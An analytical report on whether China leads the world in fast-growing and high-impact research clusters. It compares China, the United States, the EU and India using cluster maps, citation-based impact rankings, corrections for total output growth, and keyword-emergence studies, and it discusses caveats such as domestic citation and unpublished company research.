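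The results for cybersecurity are less favourable to China. In ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, eight cybersecurity clusters had a growth rating of at least 90 and at least 1,000 articles in five years. Chinese organizations appeared on 10 percent or more of the papers in only three of them, so China is unlikely to lead the other five. Two of the three were about federated learning. Since only one other cluster reached 10 percent, Chinese organizations had a lower share in at least one of the two fastest-growing clusters, which were about the security of language models and the detection of AI-generated text.

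The table lists the published results. ETO's posts on trustworthy AI and biology carry approximate dates.

| Source and date | Clusters | Selection rule | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toney and Flagg, 2021 | 126,915 in all subjects | Every cluster on the map | United States 46,837; China 36,125; all others 42,526 |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues, 2021 | 161 in AI | More than half of papers on AI; positive growth forecast | China, with 37% of papers; United States 21%; EU 16% |
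| Rahkovsky and colleagues, 2021 | 20 of those 161 | Top five in each of four categories | China 9; United States 8; EU 2; one US–EU tie |
| ETO, about 2023 | 18 in trustworthy AI | At least 25% of papers with a chosen keyword; no growth requirement | United States and China in front |
| Axios, May 2024 | Probably 20 or 21 in AI | Probably a growth rating of 90+ and 2,000+ articles in five years | China ahead of the United States in more than half |
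| Batalis, about 2025 | 15 in AI and biology | Growth rating of 75+; 500+ articles in five years | United States and China about level in papers; India close behind |
| ETO, 2026 | 14 in AI and bioinformatics | At least 20% of papers on AI; growth rating of 80+; 500+ articles in five years | Mostly Chinese and American authors; no leader named |
| ETO, 2026 | 8 in AI and cybersecurity | Growth rating of 90+; 1,000+ articles in five years | No leader named; China on at least 10% of papers in three |

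## Whether leading in paper counts means leading in research

### Influence as well as volume

A country can publish more papers on a subject than any other and still have little influence on it, because a paper count gives a landmark result the same weight as a routine one. To test how much this matters, Murdick and Klavans ranked research communities, their equivalent of clusters, by the citations per paper each was likely to receive. They then counted how many communities at each end of the ranking had the United States, China or the EU as the largest source of papers.

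Murdick and Klavans grouped papers into communities by shared references (bibliographic coupling) rather than direct citations. Two teams that publish on the same battery material in the same month can't cite each other, but if their reference lists share 15 papers, this method links them immediately. Murdick and Klavans ran the Leiden algorithm on these links for OpenAlex papers from 2014–2018, 2017–2021 and 2020–2024. Each of the three versions has roughly 100,000 communities of at least 25 papers.

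A paper can form a link before it is cited, so a new line of work can become a community almost immediately. One community in the 2024 version covers the use of foundation models (large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks) on medical images, and nearly all of its papers date from 2023 or 2024. Most of these papers were too recent to shape the Map's clusters in December 2025 and would have joined older clusters.

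In the 2018 version, the three producers led similar numbers of high-impact communities but very different numbers of low-impact ones.

| Communities in the 2018 version | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with the highest expected impact | 3,578 | 3,431 | 2,939 |
| 10,000 with the lowest expected impact | 2,935 | 914 | 5,772 |

In the 2021 version, China led 4,583 communities in the top group, about 1.7 times as many as either the United States or the EU, and only 798 in the bottom group. The three figures for the top group in 2018 add up to 9,948, so the count almost certainly compares China, the United States and the EU only with each other. A community in which India or Japan published the most would still have been counted as led by one of the three.

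These results are evidence against the idea that China leads mainly in research that few people use. But Murdick and Klavans ranked communities rather than individual papers, so China could publish the most papers in a community while American papers received most of its citations. The United States is still slightly ahead in highly cited AI papers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 46 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 to American institutions and 41 to Chinese ones, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021.

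The ranking also selects for impact, not growth, so a large, steady field can be in the top group. The two do overlap, since all ten countries and blocs that Murdick and Klavans compared increased their output faster in the top group than overall. Some of that overlap comes from the method, because the model uses growth rates, among other inputs, to predict citations.

### Growth that comes from a country's total output

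China's total research output grew by an average of 11.7 percent a year, according to Murdick and Klavans, compared with 2.4 percent for the EU and 1.2 percent for the United States. A cluster can therefore grow quickly because China already produces much of its research, even if nobody has moved into the subject. Suppose China produces 60 of a cluster's 100 papers, Chinese output rises by 11.7 percent in every subject, and everyone else's rises by 2 percent. The cluster will have about 108 papers the next year, an increase of nearly 8 percent. If China had produced only 10 of the 100 papers, the increase would be 3 percent. A list of fast-growing clusters will therefore tend to include many that China already led.

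Murdick and Klavans correct for this by subtracting each country's overall growth from its growth in the top 10,000 communities. In their example, a country's output in those communities grew by 17.0 percent a year and its total output by 3.2 percent, which leaves 13.8 percentage points. The table shows the corrected figures and, in brackets, each one's rank among the ten countries and blocs.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
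|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.7 (2nd) | 24.7 (1st) | 20.7 (1st) |
| China | 18.2 (1st) | 18.5 (6th) | 16.9 (4th) |
| European Union | 11.9 (7th) | 19.5 (5th) | 16.0 (7th) |
| United States | 10.8 (9th) | 17.0 (8th) | 13.9 (8th) |

Murdick and Klavans place the United States and the EU in the bottom third throughout, but by their own figures the EU was fifth in 2021. China and India were also among the three fastest to move away from the 10,000 communities with the lowest expected impact, while the United States and the EU were seventh or lower each time. India ranks high partly because it started small. It averages about 8 papers in each top community, compared with 36 for China, so a few extra papers raise its growth rate considerably.

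The objection is largely right about growth. In 2024 China was only 3 points ahead of the United States after the correction, while the gap in their overall growth was more than 10 points. Most of China's faster growth in high-impact communities therefore came from the growth of Chinese research as a whole. China still leads the same clusters, but leading many fast-growing clusters is weak evidence of skill in picking promising subjects.

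Murdick and Klavans' second measure, the observed-to-expected ratio, shows where a country concentrates its research. It divides the country's papers in a community by the number it would have there if its share of the community matched its share of the world's papers. A country that produces 20 percent of the world's papers would be expected to have 40 in a community of 200. If it has 60, the ratio is 1.5.

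They class a country as above expected only if chance would produce such a high count less than 5 percent of the time. A country with 60 papers when 40 were expected easily passes this test. In a community of 25 papers, a country with six when five were expected does not, although its ratio is 1.2. A country can also lead a community in which its ratio is below one. If it produces 30 percent of the world's papers and 25 percent of a community's, its ratio there is 0.83, but it may well be the largest producer.

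### Differences within AI

China is far ahead when AI is treated as a single category. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* gives it nearly 36 percent of AI papers in 2025, compared with less than 25 percent for the United States and the EU together. Research on language models looks very different. Murdick and Klavans searched each community's most characteristic phrases for terms such as GPT and BERT, two families of language models. They found nine matching communities in the 2018 version and 92 in the 2024 version.

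Those 92 communities contain 30,220 papers, of which the United States contributed 5,537, China 2,819 and the EU 2,374. The United States led 51 of the communities by more than ten percentage points. At least one EU country was among the top ten contributors in 72, but the EU as a whole rarely exceeded its expected level.

This is compatible with CSET's 2024 finding that China was ahead in most of AI's hottest fields, because natural language processing, which includes language models, was an exception. Murdick and Klavans's search also left out communities that apply transformers, the neural network design behind most language models, to images, so it missed some work in computer vision, where China was ahead. The language-model communities are also much smaller than CSET's fields, averaging about 330 papers each, while CSET's fields probably each had at least 2,000 recent articles. Some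 of the American lead may also come from medicine rather than from work on the models themselves, since one of the 92 communities is about testing language models on medical licensing exams.

Missing data makes the American lead less certain. The three totals cover at most 36 percent of the papers, and the rest come from other countries or have no known country. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39 percent of 2024 AI papers in OpenAlex, the database that Murdick and Klavans used. If the same share were missing here, about 11,900 papers would have no known country, more than four times the American lead over China. China would catch up only if its share of those papers exceeded the American share by about 23 percentage points, which would take a strong bias against Chinese papers in the data.

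Broad labels hide similar differences in other technologies. The table gives the number of papers from each producer in the 2024 version.

| Technology | Communities | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 92 | 2,819 | 5,537 | 2,374 |
| CRISPR and gene editing | 41 | 1,907 | 2,828 | 1,077 |
| Synthetic biology | 56 | 2,998 | 2,811 | 2,490 |
| Metal 3D printing | 64 | 3,351 | 1,550 | 2,163 |
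| Perovskite solar cells | 115 | 9,735 | 2,218 | 2,152 |
| Catalysts for green hydrogen | 232 | 13,751 | 2,245 | 2,660 |

Even where China's lead is very large, the others have specialties. In lithium-ion batteries, China published 4.6 times as many papers as the United States and led the core chemistry, while the United States was above expected in narrower subjects such as how silicon anodes age in storage. In green hydrogen, eight communities are highly cited and strongly influence other communities. China was above expected in seven of them, the EU in four and the United States in none.

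### Citation incentives and unpublished company research

Rankings by impact depend on citations, which researchers can inflate. Murdick and Klavans warn that China's system for evaluating research strongly rewards citations, and that this has measurably affected international citation rankings. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. They consider China's high rank consistent with a real shift toward high-impact research, but they advise being careful about the size of that shift and checking it against other evidence, such as patent licensing and where trained researchers go to work.

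Their main defense is that they compare each country with its own baseline, so a constant habit of citing compatriots would affect a country's level but not its trend. This defense works better for the growth rankings than for the count of 4,583 communities that China led. If Chinese papers cite one another heavily, the communities where they are most numerous will tend to rank higher for impact.

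There is good evidence that Chinese papers are cited disproportionately by other Chinese papers. NBER's *China’s Rise in Global Research* (2026), which summarizes a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, reports that 58 to 68 percent of citations to Chinese papers come from other Chinese papers. China produced 32 percent of the world's papers in 2022, so the share would be about a third if researchers cited without regard to country. In an older brief with data up to 2019, CSET found a share of 65 percent for China's highly cited AI papers. China's citations therefore rise partly because its own output rises. This isn't proof of gaming, because researchers may know their compatriots' work better.

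Unpublished research also biases the counts, probably against the United States. According to Stanford HAI, companies wrote 11.5 percent of the AI papers from known types of institution in 2024, but produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 on their own. The research organization Epoch AI chooses these models for technical advances, historical significance or citations. American institutions took part in 50 of the models and Chinese institutions in 30, though Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, an online summary of the same report, gives 59 and 35. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models.

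Companies also wrote fewer of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024 than in 2022, down from 19 to six. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share with a company author had fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. The number of company papers could still have risen, because the conferences grew quickly.

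Other evidence shows that companies still publish a great deal. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that the number of company papers on the preprint server arXiv grew moderately between 2021 and 2025. Of the 28,370 AI preprints from 2025 whose authors' institutions could be classified, 35 percent had a company author. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that Google and Microsoft published more papers on foundation models than any other institutions.

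The main uncertainty is how much research companies leave unpublished, which paper counts can't measure. Stanford HAI attributes about a quarter of American AI papers to companies, compared with 18 percent of Chinese ones, so if companies in both countries published less, the American count would probably fall more. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis* says that research in American company laboratories is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

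### Following trends and starting them

*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026) uses two main measures, neither based on citation counts. The first, emergence, identifies subjects that are gathering attention. The team looked for groups of 25 related keywords that were moving closer together in research and whose central keyword was common and growing rapidly. They then identified the scientists working closest to each group.

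Chinese scientists appeared in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with about four times as many people in each. By 2018 China also produced the most emerging papers relative to its total output, so its size alone does not explain the lead. Chinese researchers also do not appear to be following only each other, because the result changed little when the team rebuilt its model without Chinese papers.

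This is the independent evidence that comes closest to confirming that China leads in fast-growing research, because it selects subjects partly by growth and does not rely on citations. Its emerging areas are groups of keywords, so it can't confirm a count of clusters. It also doesn't show whether the work in those areas is good. It covers only papers in English, so it shares the Map's gap in Chinese-language research.

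The second measure, prescience, identifies papers that were unusual when they appeared but resembled normal research two years later. For each paper, a model estimates how likely its combination of ideas was at publication and two years later. A paper whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gets a high score. Lockhart and colleagues calculate prescience separately for a paper's keywords and for the journals it cites, which show how it combines disciplines.

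China has the largest share of papers with prescient keywords, but the United States and Europe lead in prescient combinations of disciplines, even after adjusting for total output. The United States also has an advantage in prescience in AI. A country can therefore lead many growing clusters without having started the research in them.

However, prescience does not show that a paper caused the change that followed. Lockhart and colleagues note that unusual work may be more likely to start a trend if it comes from a prestigious country or institution, which could explain some of the American lead. The two-year window also misses ideas that take longer to spread.

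The 2026 tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, counts papers from 2021 to 2025 that were among the 10 percent most cited in each of 74 technologies. China had the most such papers in 69 technologies, up from 66 in the previous five-year period. In 41 technologies, including machine learning, China had more than three times as many as its nearest competitor and at least eight of the top ten institutions.

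The tracker confirms, as Murdick and Klavans's ranking of communities cannot, that China leads in highly cited papers and not just in subjects that attract citations. But domestic citations can inflate its results too, and its broad technology categories can hide differences like those within AI. It also doesn't select technologies for growth. ASPI describes the results as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future technological level, not its current one.

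China overtook the United States in three technologies in ASPI's 2026 tracker, including natural language processing. This may be compatible with the American lead in language models, because ASPI counts only highly cited papers across natural language processing up to 2025, while Murdick and Klavans count all papers on language models up to 2024. The United States could have more papers on language models while China has more of the highly cited papers in the wider field. China may also have taken the lead in 2025, since ASPI describes the earlier American advantage as narrow.
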